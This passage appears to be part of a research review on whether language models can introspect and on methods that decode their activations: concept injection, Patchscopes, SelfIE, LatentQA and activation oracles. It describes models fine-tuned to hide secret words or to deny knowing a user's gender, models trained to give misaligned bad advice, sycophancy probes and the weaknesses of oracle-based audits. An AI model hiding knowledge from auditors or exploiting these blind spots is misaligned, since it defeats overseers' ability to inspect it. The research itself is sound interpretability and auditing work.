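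Evidence from inside another model partly supports them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026, with Lindsey as a co-author) traced detection in Gemma-3-27B to two groups of features. By default, "gate" features push the model toward answering no. "Evidence carrier" features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many different directions and switch the gates off. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on the same gates, so the model can answer yes or no without most of the information about which concept it was. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

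However, steering alone does not easily explain all the correct names. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, also tested Gemma-3-27B, this time with a plain gray image in the prompt. When asked about injected thoughts, the model detected the injection and wrote the exact concept in 31.3% of trials. It wrote the concept in only 3.3% when given the same injection but asked for the first word that came to mind. The question about thoughts evidently helped the model produce the right word. This might be because the model gained access to the injected concept, or because steering can more easily put a word into a blank labeled "thought" than into an answer to a request for any word. Of five other models, four showed no such advantage and one couldn't be compared. The gap between detection and naming was extreme in Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported 61% of injections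 but wrote the exact concept in only 3.3% of trials.

A model may also retain information about an injected concept without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts only while the model was reading earlier text. According to Lederman and Mahowald, the study found that the stored results of this processing still helped the model pick the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist in a model without the model recognizing it as an injected thought.

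### An injection or just something odd

A model that answers yes whenever its state is unusual would do well in Lindsey's test, because the injections were the only unusual thing in the test. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but put a sentence in the prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

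When limited to yes or no answers, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections and rarely raised false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also often reported an injection on trials with the manipulative prompt. When Singh and colleagues added an option for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Llama mostly chose the injection option, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models.

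The finding undermines the claim that models recognize interference with their activations, but it matters less for whether a report is faithful. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread probably represents bread strongly. If it then reports an injected thought about bread, it correctly identifies the content of its state but is wrong about where that content came from.

Singh and colleagues also object, more generally, that a program could detect injections well by printing "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size, but few people would call that introspection. For introspection, Lindsey also requires the model to represent internally that a thought is present, but concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of this.

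Concept injection at least guarantees that the answer is not in the prompt, a guarantee that other tests of introspection lack. In a 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the model's first layer had processed them, and these predicted one set of labels as well as the models did. For another set, Singh and colleagues scrambled the data so that the labels no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the most common label. The models' success in the original study therefore doesn't require privileged information.

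### Training and story framing

Experiments with known concepts can also test some of the explanations for the comics. If training mainly taught models to hide their states, a model with less training should report them more accurately. Macar and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-3-27B trained only to predict text. It claimed to detect an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its reports did not indicate whether there had been one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to detect injections first appeared after training that compared better and worse answers. Training only to imitate good answers did not produce it.

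Yet some training does suppress correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of both detecting and naming correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. Less safety training could therefore make reports more sensitive or merely less discriminating. Telling which requires counting false alarms, which the comics study could not do.

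The same researchers also varied the format of the conversation. False alarms stayed at 0% when they swapped the user and assistant roles or removed them. But the model began to confabulate when they asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state, or set up a dialogue between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob. A fictional format can therefore make a model report injected thoughts when researchers know there are none. This makes the role-play explanation of GPT-4o's comics considerably more likely, though it doesn't prove it.

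### Confusing a thought with something seen

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked their models to report separately what they saw in an image and what thought, if any, someone had injected. Gemma-3-27B rarely kept the two apart. In one successful case, it was shown a laptop while the researchers injected "airplane", and it reported seeing a laptop and having an injected thought about an airplane. At the layer that worked best with a gray image, showing an unrelated object instead reduced correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%.

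Gemma reported seeing the injected concept more often when the researchers injected it more strongly. With the gray image, the rate rose from 0% to 51% of trials. When they injected the concept at layer 21, at the positions that hold the image, the model reported seeing it in almost half the trials and reported an injected thought in at most 2%.

With one rewording of the prompt, Gemma also made the opposite mistake, reporting an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures when the researchers had injected nothing. It named associations with the object in the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog, so its answers depended on what it was processing and were not pure guesses from the prior.

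A model can also misreport its own intentions. Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, the model often said it had meant the word and invented a reason for thinking of it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, which is evidence that it consults them when judging whether it meant a word.

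## Inserting an activation into a prompt and asking what it means

To find out what an ordinary activation contains, researchers can copy it into a second prompt, in place of a word, and let a language model continue the text. The model that produced the activation is the *target*, and the model that describes it is the *verbalizer*. The two are often the same model. Unlike concept injection, this method doesn't require researchers to choose a concept first.

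### From one run to another

Suppose a target has processed the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a researcher wants to know which country it associates with this person. The method in *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) has four steps:

1. Run the target on the sentence and save the activation h at the last token of the name, for example at layer 15.
2. If the verbalizer is a different model, convert h to its format with a function f. Otherwise, leave h unchanged.
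3. Start the verbalizer on a new prompt, such as "The country of origin for x", where x is a placeholder.
4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with f(h), and let the verbalizer continue the text.

The verbalizer might continue with "is Pakistan". Its prompt doesn't contain the name Mohammad Aziz, so anything specific to him must have come through h. But h may have held only the name, in which case the verbalizer supplied the country itself.

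In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed nearly the same method at the same time, but with a more open question. Their prompt contains a user message of five placeholders, followed by the start of a reply in which the model promises to summarize the message. At layer 3, they overwrite the placeholders with the activation, and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat writes the summary.

Language models tend to keep writing once they have started, so Chen and colleagues also score each word of the summary by how much it depends on the activation:

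score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, h) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

This is a no-signal control for single words. If the summary is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the model would probably write "tourist attraction" after "Mount Everest is a popular" even without h, so those words get a low score. But a high score doesn't show that the activation contained the fact. If the verbalizer's first word is "Pakistan", the score will be high even if h contained only the name, because the verbalizer would be unlikely to write "Pakistan" without the name.

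Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out the same limit. The layers after the insertion can add information, so the verbalizer's description may contain more than the activation held. In one example, the target model's input was "Diana, Princess of Wales". The verbalizer described a country in the United Kingdom from the layer 1 activation, a royal title from layer 4, and Diana herself from layer 6, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. Diana's identity must have come from the activation, but the verbalizer could have added the dates and the marriage from its own knowledge.

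### Early results and their weak points

Chen and colleagues tested SelfIE on short texts from TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. The verbalizer received the activation for an object and chose between two possible states of that object. It was right 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about half for guessing, and did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. The state can be inferred from the text, so the test shows only that the activation retains some of the information in the target's input.

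Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with a trained linear probe on 12 kinds of factual and commonsense questions, such as who runs a company or what currency a country uses. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. For chief executives, it was right 48% of the time and the probe 5%. But the researchers had kept only questions that the model, GPT-J, could answer when asked in ordinary text, and GPT-J was also the verbalizer. GPT-J could therefore already produce every answer and needed only the name of the company or country from the activation.

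*Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) describes a test in which the verbalizer's prior knowledge leads to the wrong answer. The target is given text about an object with an unusual color, such as a purple banana, and the verbalizer has to choose between that color and the usual one. The answer "yellow" would come from prior knowledge. Such a test can reveal that a verbalizer ignores the activation, but the correct answer is still in the text given to the target.

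Verbalizers without special training are also sensitive to the prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) inserted activations from scientific documents into Qwen3-4B. When asked for the document's topic, the model replied that the document was empty. When the prompt instead introduced a scientific abstract for the model to continue, the output reflected the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition.

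### Training the verbalizer

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) attributes this brittleness to the model's lack of training on such input. Its solution, first posted in December 2024, is to train a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations. The task is also called LatentQA, and the training method is called *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT).

LIT's training data pairs a target model's activations with questions and answers about how the target would behave. The activations come from prompts that put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before a question such as "What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions and answers. One pair might be "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate." The 16,732 examples cover goals, personas and information given in a text. The verbalizer receives the target's layer-15 activations at its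 own first layer, and training makes the correct answer more probable. Unlike Patchscopes, LIT usually inserts the activations for all the tokens of a text.

Pan and colleagues noticed that the verbalizer could learn to copy the instruction from the activations at the instruction's own tokens. So they sometimes gave the verbalizer only the activations for the question about the sky, which still contain some information about the pirate because attention moves it there.

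On six of the question types that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used, LIT averaged 70% and Patchscopes 32%, both with Llama-3-8B. A linear probe averaged 38%, but Pan and colleagues took its figures from the earlier study of GPT-J, so LIT and the probe were tested on different models.

They also told the target to pretend to be one of 25 scientists and gave the verbalizer only the activations for the user's later messages. GPT-4 used the verbalizer's answers to pick the scientist from the list and was right in 92% of cases. It did worse when given the visible conversation instead, including the target's replies. The method could therefore help someone who can't see a hidden instruction. But the scientist's name was part of the target's input, so anyone with the full input could read it there.

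Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer may make things up, since nobody knows the true content of an activation. They argue that it couldn't score so well on these tests if it were making up its answers. This argument works only if a verbalizer that learned nothing about the target's own knowledge would score badly on them.

### The same questions without an activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested that assumption in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first posted in September 2025). *Privileged information* is information about a model that an activation holds but that can't be obtained from the input text alone. If the target reads "My name is Mohammad Aziz", a country that it has learned to associate with him is privileged information, but his name is not.

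The simplest baseline was an untrained copy of the verbalizer that received the input text and the question but no activation. Li and colleagues used the six kinds of questions from the LatentQA study and counted a response as correct if the right answer appeared in its first 20 tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

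These questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer reads privileged information. LIT did beat the baseline with Llama on questions about an athlete's sport (84% against 76%) and position (66% against 59%), and both differences were statistically significant. The activations may have helped there, but the baseline model tends to write longer answers, which the 20-token limit penalizes.

Some of LIT's answers suggest how it uses the text. Given a passage about the back of a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, it answered that New Zealand's official currency was the "New Zealand fifty-cent coin". When Li and colleagues reworded the question to claim that the currency must be the shekel, LIT's answer agreed with the claim. The Patchscopes average varied with how the tests were run, rising from 38% to 49% when they ran the same tests one after another instead of in parallel on separate processors.

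### Recovering the text first

The baseline shows that the text is sufficient, but a verbalizer receives only activations. To test whether the text can be recovered from these, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the input from layer-15 activations. With the activations for all tokens, the reconstructions were nearly perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13, and the reconstructions kept the structure but often got the names wrong. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

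They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model and asked it the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama. The last column uses the better of the two models that reconstructed text from one activation.

| Question about | Original text | LIT | Text from all activations | Patchscopes | Text from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 82 | 79 | 82 | 31 | 44 |
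| A food's country | 58 | 45 | 59 | 21 | 25 |
| An athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 58 | 41 | 21 |
| An athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 76 | 73 | 49 |
| A product's maker | 67 | 67 | 68 | 32 | 39 |
| A star's constellation | 43 | 41 | 42 | 28 | 5 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 | 38 | 31 |

Answering from recovered text is called *text inversion*. If t is a possible input text and q is the question, a verbalizer that works this way computes

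p(answer | h, q) = Σ p(t | h) · p(answer | t, q)

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The activation affects only the first factor, which says what the text probably was. The second factor is the verbalizer's own knowledge.

With all the activations, text inversion matches LIT's average. With one activation it scores lower than Patchscopes, but Patchscopes had more than one chance at each question. Li and colleagues inserted each activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted the question as correct if any of the answers was right. With a single insertion layer, Patchscopes averaged only about 10%.

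The experiment shows that text inversion could produce these scores, but not that LIT's verbalizer works this way, since two systems can give the same answers by different means. Finding out where the answers come from requires a target and a verbalizer with different knowledge.

### Teaching the target facts that the verbalizer lacks

Li and colleagues created such a difference with *PersonaQA*, a set of facts that gives each of 72 invented people a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained a target on 500 biographies and interviews per person, then gave it the sentence "My name is" followed by one of the names. They passed the resulting activations to a verbalizer that had not been trained on these texts and asked it questions about the person.

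There were three versions of the facts, each with its own target:

- In the plausible version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes biryani and cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers reassigned the facts at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, everything is made up, including the names. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

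The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Llama. "Text only" is the baseline that sees the name but no activation.

| Facts | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Board game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Text only | 36 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 22 | 11 |
| | Patchscopes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| | LIT | 72 | 19 | 1 | 33 | 29 | 42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
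| | Patchscopes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 24 | 27 |
| | LIT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT's accuracy on countries fell from 72% to 3% once the name no longer revealed the country. The target model had learned the facts, at least in the fantasy version. When Li and colleagues asked it directly, it got 86% of the countries right and between 50% and 92% of the other facts.

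With Ministral, the contrast was even sharper. LIT got 100% of the plausible countries right, compared with 3% for the text-only baseline, but only 1% of the shuffled facts. The baseline did badly mostly because Ministral refused to answer or used up its 20 tokens on conversational filler, so beating a text-only baseline isn't enough to show that a verbalizer reads privileged information.

Patchscopes still got about a quarter of the shuffled sports and board games right. Li and colleagues suspected that this was because it had so many attempts. To check, they asked an ordinary model the same questions repeatedly without inserting an activation, and again accepted any correct answer. It got 19% right for both sports and board games. As with the best-of-five brain reconstructions, many attempts can produce successes without any signal.

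### Whose knowledge the answers reflect

A wrong answer can also show where the verbalizer's information came from. Li and colleagues rescored the verbalizer's answers about the target trained on shuffled facts, using the original, plausible facts, which this target had never learned, as the correct answers. LIT's accuracy on countries was 94% by this measure. For Mohammad Aziz, its typical answer was Pakistan, although the target had learned France.

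The 94% shows that LIT did not report what the target had learned about the person, but not whether the stereotype came from the verbalizer or the target. The verbalizer may have recovered the name and guessed the country from it. But the target was already a language model before it learned the shuffled facts, so it presumably also associated the name with Pakistan, and its activation may still have reflected that association.

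In a reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on an extended fantasy version, with 200 people and at most 10 possible answers per question, and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on these people. Those activations could not contain the invented facts, so a faithful verbalizer could not have reported them. Yet averaged over the six questions, LIT was right 27% of the time and Patchscopes 37%. The verbalizer must have produced the correct answers from its own training on these people or by guessing among the few possible answers.

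When the target had learned the facts too, the averages were no higher, at 24% for LIT and 35% for Patchscopes. The comparison is not strict, because these figures come from people the verbalizer had not learned about, while the other test used names it had learned. Still, the results don't suggest that the target's knowledge contributed much.

### Why a copy of the target hides the problem

In most earlier tests, the verbalizer was a copy of the target. The activations then need no conversion, but both models also encode the same facts, so the factor p(answer | t, q) in the formula for text inversion is about the same for both. A verbalizer that recovers only the text will therefore tend to give the answer the target would have given, whether or not that answer was in the activation.

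Checking the answers against the target's behavior doesn't solve this. If Llama wrongly believes that an athlete plays basketball, a copy of Llama used as the verbalizer will probably make the same mistake once it recovers the athlete's name. Someone could easily take the shared error as proof that the verbalizer had read the target's belief.

Using a different model as the verbalizer would help, but when Li and colleagues used Ministral to verbalize Llama's activations, LIT's accuracy was only 0% to 20% on the six original kinds of questions. They say their training may have been inadequate, and Zhao and colleagues later got a separate model to work as well as a copy of the target model, so this is probably not a basic limit. PersonaQA still uses related models, which is convenient, and changes only the information one of them has learned.

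### Whether the facts were in the activation

The zeros for the fantasy facts are hard to interpret because the activations may not have contained those facts. Li and colleagues showed that the target could produce "Veloria" when prompted with "Gravos Brixuna is from", but not that the activation for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" already contained Veloria. The target may keep the fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text calls for a country. In that case, a faithful verbalizer should output that the country can't be determined from the activation.

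The best evidence that these activations contain such facts comes from linear probes, which Li and colleagues trained on activations for 160 people from the extended fantasy version and tested on 40 others. The probes averaged about 25% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among 10 equally common answers, which is weak evidence that some of the information was there. In the shuffled and fantasy experiments, LIT also had to read activations from a target whose training had changed since the verbalizer was trained, and in the fantasy version it had to produce names it had never seen. The shuffled version is the fairer test because France and skiing are ordinary answers.

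The experiments show that these verbalizers give specific answers when they have no good basis for them. "Pakistan" was a wrong report of what the target had learned, whether or not the activation encoded France. The experiments don't establish that activations hold nothing beyond the text, or that no method could read such information.

One of Li and colleagues' own experiments suggests that a verbalizer can sometimes read such knowledge. They gave the target a person's shuffled facts without the name, ending the text with "Their name is". The verbalizer had learned only the plausible facts, so it couldn't work out the name from the description. When reading activations from the target's last layers, it still produced part of the right name in up to 14% of cases, though never the full name. The figure was 0% when the target had also learned only the plausible facts. Li and colleagues explain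 that the target was about to write the first name, so a logit lens might have been enough. But the name was in neither the input nor the verbalizer's knowledge, so this looks like privileged information, even if only about the next word.

Li and colleagues tested models with about 8 billion parameters, mostly on short factual questions. LIT's training data was also narrow, and *Activation Oracles* (2025) aimed to train verbalizers on a much wider range of tasks. To test such verbalizers, Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently after reading the same text. If inserting the target's activation changes the verbalizer's answer to match the target's, the verbalizer may be reading the target's knowledge from the activation.

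## Activation oracles trained to answer questions about activations

The verbalizers in the PersonaQA experiments had been trained only on questions about how a model would behave after a given instruction. With broader training, a verbalizer might learn to read information that is in neither the target's input nor the verbalizer's own weights. Karvonen and others tested this idea in *Activation Oracles*, published in December 2025. They trained language models, which they called *activation oracles*, to answer any question about another model's activations. They made oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, each starting as a copy of its target.

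### Adding activations to the prompt

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, one question mark per activation as a placeholder, and then the question. Let h be the oracle's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer, and v the activation from the target. The researchers rescale v to the length of h and add it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the rule shrinks v to length 10 before using it. The oracle can therefore accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without anyone adjusting the scale. But the rule keeps only the direction of v, so the oracle can't distinguish a strong activation from a weak one that points the same way.

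In their LatentQA work, Pan and colleagues overwrote the placeholder's activation. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the activations at the placeholders grew during training by a factor of 20 when they inserted v after the first layer, and by a factor of 100,000 when they inserted it after the second. They fixed the problem by instead adding v to the placeholder's activation, scaled to match that activation's length.

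### A million training examples

The training data for the open-weight models had three parts:

- 64,000 examples came from Pan and colleagues' questions about how a model with a given instruction would behave.
- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 were *context prediction* tasks, in which the oracle receives the activations for one or more consecutive tokens and has to write the text that came before or after them.

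Context prediction needs no human labels because the answers come from the text itself, so researchers can make any number of examples from web pages and chats. Anthropic compares the task's role to that of pretraining in language models, which learn from raw text before they learn to answer questions.

The researchers trained two Qwen3-8B oracles on 400,000 examples each to test whether context prediction helps. One was trained only on the two kinds of questions, while context prediction made up 60% of the other's examples. The second oracle did better on most tests despite being trained on far fewer questions, and an oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

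Context prediction also makes text inversion a greater concern. In about half of the context-prediction examples, the oracle must produce the preceding text, which directly trains it to recover the target's input. Predicting the following text might teach it to read the target's predictions, but the oracle could also recover the earlier text and continue it. A convincing test of an oracle therefore needs a question that can't be answered from the input text.

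### A secret word that is not in the text

Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B from earlier work by Cywiński and others. As in the party game Taboo, each version had learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever stating it. The researchers gave these models prompts like "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?", then passed the activations for the prompt to the oracle and asked it for the secret word.

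The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for a method based on the logit lens, the best earlier method that uses a model's internal states.

Text inversion can't explain this result, because all 20 models receive the same prompts. An oracle that recovered only the prompt, even perfectly, would assign each word the same probability for every model, so on average it could be right for at most one model in 20, or 5%. The oracle's own knowledge can't explain the result either, because the researchers trained it only on the original Gemma, before the fine-tuning that added the secrets. To reach 21%, the oracle must have gotten some information about the secret word from the activations.

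The oracle's score depends on which activations it receives. It did noticeably better with only the activation from the token that opens the assistant's turn than with the activations from the whole prompt, though on other tests the whole prompt usually worked better. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the answer in advance and so can't choose the tokens that give the best score.

The researchers also tested models that had learned to assume the user was a particular gender and to deny knowing it. The oracle identified the assumed gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a third test, the secret was an instruction given to the target in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle scored 59%, and the best earlier method based on internal states scored 52%. Because the input contained the encoded instruction, this test doesn't rule out text inversion. Clever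 prompting got the target to reveal the instruction more often than the oracle identified it.

### Facts and bad advice from fine-tuning

Karvonen and colleagues also made their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA test, with 100 invented people. The name in the prompt gives no clue to the facts about that person, and the oracle had never learned those facts.

Across the open-weight models, untrained copies used as verbalizers got about 5% of the facts right, while fully trained oracles got about 14%. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. But Haiku oracles with narrower training did about as well, so broader training doesn't explain that score.

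The improvement from 5% to 14% is encouraging but small, and some of it may come from better guessing, since a trained oracle is more likely to give an answer in the right form. A stricter baseline would use the same trained oracle with activations from the original model, which never learned the facts. The scores may also be low partly because the facts were not reliably present in the target models' activations. These models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, for which guessing gives 50%.

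For the last main test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports or give bad medical advice, which made six models. Training of this kind can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too. They ran each model and its original version on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference:

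Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

Both models read the same text, so subtraction removes much of what their activations share and leaves mainly the effect of the fine-tuning. The oracle described the difference ten times. An agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both models, read the descriptions and stated what it thought the fine-tuning was about. Another model graded this hypothesis from 1 to 5.

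The average score was about 2, the same as with an existing method that requires tuning for each task and slightly higher than for an agent that could only talk to the models. A score of 2 means that the agent roughly identified the subject, such as finance or medicine, but didn't notice that the advice was bad. The result shows that oracles can help find the topic of fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that they can reveal misaligned goals.

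Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher scores were possible, since only one of the six models often misbehaved on unrelated questions, doing so in 18% of its answers. But each of the six had learned from bad advice in a particular field, and a better method of reading activations might have detected that.

### Vague and invented answers

The original paper warned that oracles often guess wrong, and that they usually answer anyway because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Anthropic adds that an oracle might combine clues that the target never combined. Suppose the target's activations contain several clues about a user, but the target has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to identify users might make that inference itself and report it as the target's belief. The answer could be true of the user and based on information in the activations, but wrong about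 what the target had inferred.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes three problems that Jakkli and others reported in March 2026. Oracles gave answers too general to prove wrong. They also invented details. When they were right, they might only have recovered the nearby text, so it was hard to tell whether they had read anything more.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found similar problems in oracles that they trained to read Claude Opus 4.6, using only Pan and colleagues' questions for the question-answering stage. Rewording the question moved scores by about 10 points in either direction. One test, for example, could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or ask whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern. For a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave the unrelated explanation that users choose the name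 "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. In one test, some oracles that had first trained on two or three million context prediction tasks ignored the question and tried to write out the preceding text.

These oracles had a simpler training recipe than those of Karvonen and colleagues, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this probably made the failures worse.

### How a question suggests its own answer

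An oracle's prior depends on the question, much as GPT-4o's prior depended on the genre of its answer. Suppose that, without any information from the activation, an oracle would name ethical concern 5% of the time when asked why the assistant answered as it did, but would say yes 50% of the time when asked directly whether ethical concern was the reason. Suppose also that it gives each answer with the probability that follows from Bayes' theorem. The table shows how often it would then report ethical concern:

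| Evidence in the activation | Open question | Direct question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% |
| 100 to 1 for ethical concern | 84% | 99% |

With the open question, a report of ethical concern is about 17 times as likely when the activation contains the evidence as when it contains none. With the direct question, it is only twice as likely. The direct question produces more correct reports, but each report is a much weaker sign that the activation contains the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly argue that a description is stronger evidence if nobody suggested its content, because the oracle can build a plausible answer from what a question suggests.

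One way to cancel out an oracle's prior is to ask the same question about different activations and compare the responses, since the prior is the same each time. This matters in a case that Bauer and colleagues found, where they asked an oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, or telling users what they wanted to hear. The oracle nearly always answered no, so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

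They then measured how strongly the oracle favored "yes" over "no" for each example. When they compared a sycophantic example with an ordinary one, the oracle favored "yes" more strongly for the sycophantic one 83% of the time. Bauer and colleagues conclude that some of the poor results Jakkli and others reported came from this bias toward "no", not from an inability to read the activations. The comparative measure also changed much less when they reworded the question. But it requires examples of both kinds, and an auditor with a single suspicious activation may have nothing suitable to compare it with.

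### Training better oracles

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce vague and invented answers by changing the training of an oracle for Qwen3-8B in four ways.

The most effective change was to the questions. The questions in Pan and colleagues' dataset often ask about details of an instruction that the activations may not contain, which could teach an oracle to guess. For the new dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a passage of the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part, which the oracle had to answer from the activations for the first part. Sonnet was told to choose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

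The other changes were taking activations from five neighboring layers at once, doing context prediction on text the target had written, and doubling the strength of the added activations.

Together, these changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435 on AObench, a new set of tests on which guessing scores 0. The new questions alone raised the score to 0.310. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Invented details at first became more common, probably because the new questions encouraged more specific claims, but the score for avoiding them otherwise rose from 68.8% to 84.6%.

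Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in ability as marginal and say the main improvement is that the oracles are easier to use. Language models judged many of the answers, and their judgments were noisy. Oracles given additional training on narrow tasks never did better than simple linear probes. The new questions don't completely rule out text inversion, because an oracle could recover the first part of the reasoning and predict the rest, which a copy of the target should be good at.

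A baseline that reads the full text can show whether this shortcut is enough. In one test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen3-8B answering from the full text. This suggests the activations added useful information, although the oracle's training on other questions may also have helped.

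Bauer and colleagues also found that sampling several answers can help identify when the oracle is guessing. In the Taboo test, an oracle that read one activation was right 46.6% of the time. They sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. In the 19.4% of cases that remained, the oracle was right 94.3% of the time. This filter is useful when the oracle's guesses vary, but it can't detect an error that the oracle makes every time.

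### Reading oneself and reading another model

Most oracles start as copies of the model they explain. Zhao and colleagues found that a separate model could answer questions about the source text roughly as well as a copy could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for using copies, and it tested explanations of a model's features as well as of its input.

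Researchers trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names". They then tested the models on held-out features, which had reference descriptions, and on ordinary activations, which they had not used in training.

In the table, the score for features measures how similar the description is to the reference. The score for activations measures how well the description predicts which tokens in a text match the activation's direction. Both have a maximum of 100.

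| Model that writes the description | Features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (a copy of the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained adapter at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained adapter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| None (description of the most similar training feature) | 58.5 | 38.9 |

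The copy did much better than Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama model, especially on ordinary activations. But Llama-3-8B, a different model from the same family, did just as well as the copy, so the describing model doesn't have to be identical to the target to have this advantage.

A more likely explanation is that related models represent information in similar formats. The larger Llama model needed an adapter to convert the target's activations. When the researchers began by training this adapter to match the two models' activations, the score on ordinary activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. Li, Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that similarity between two models' activations predicts how well one model can describe the other.

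A shared format also reduces the training needed. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy reached 89% of its final score on ordinary activations, while Qwen3-8B reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower.

The researchers also tested whether a model can predict the effects of changes to its own activations. They ran Qwen3-8B on an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Rome. A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B.

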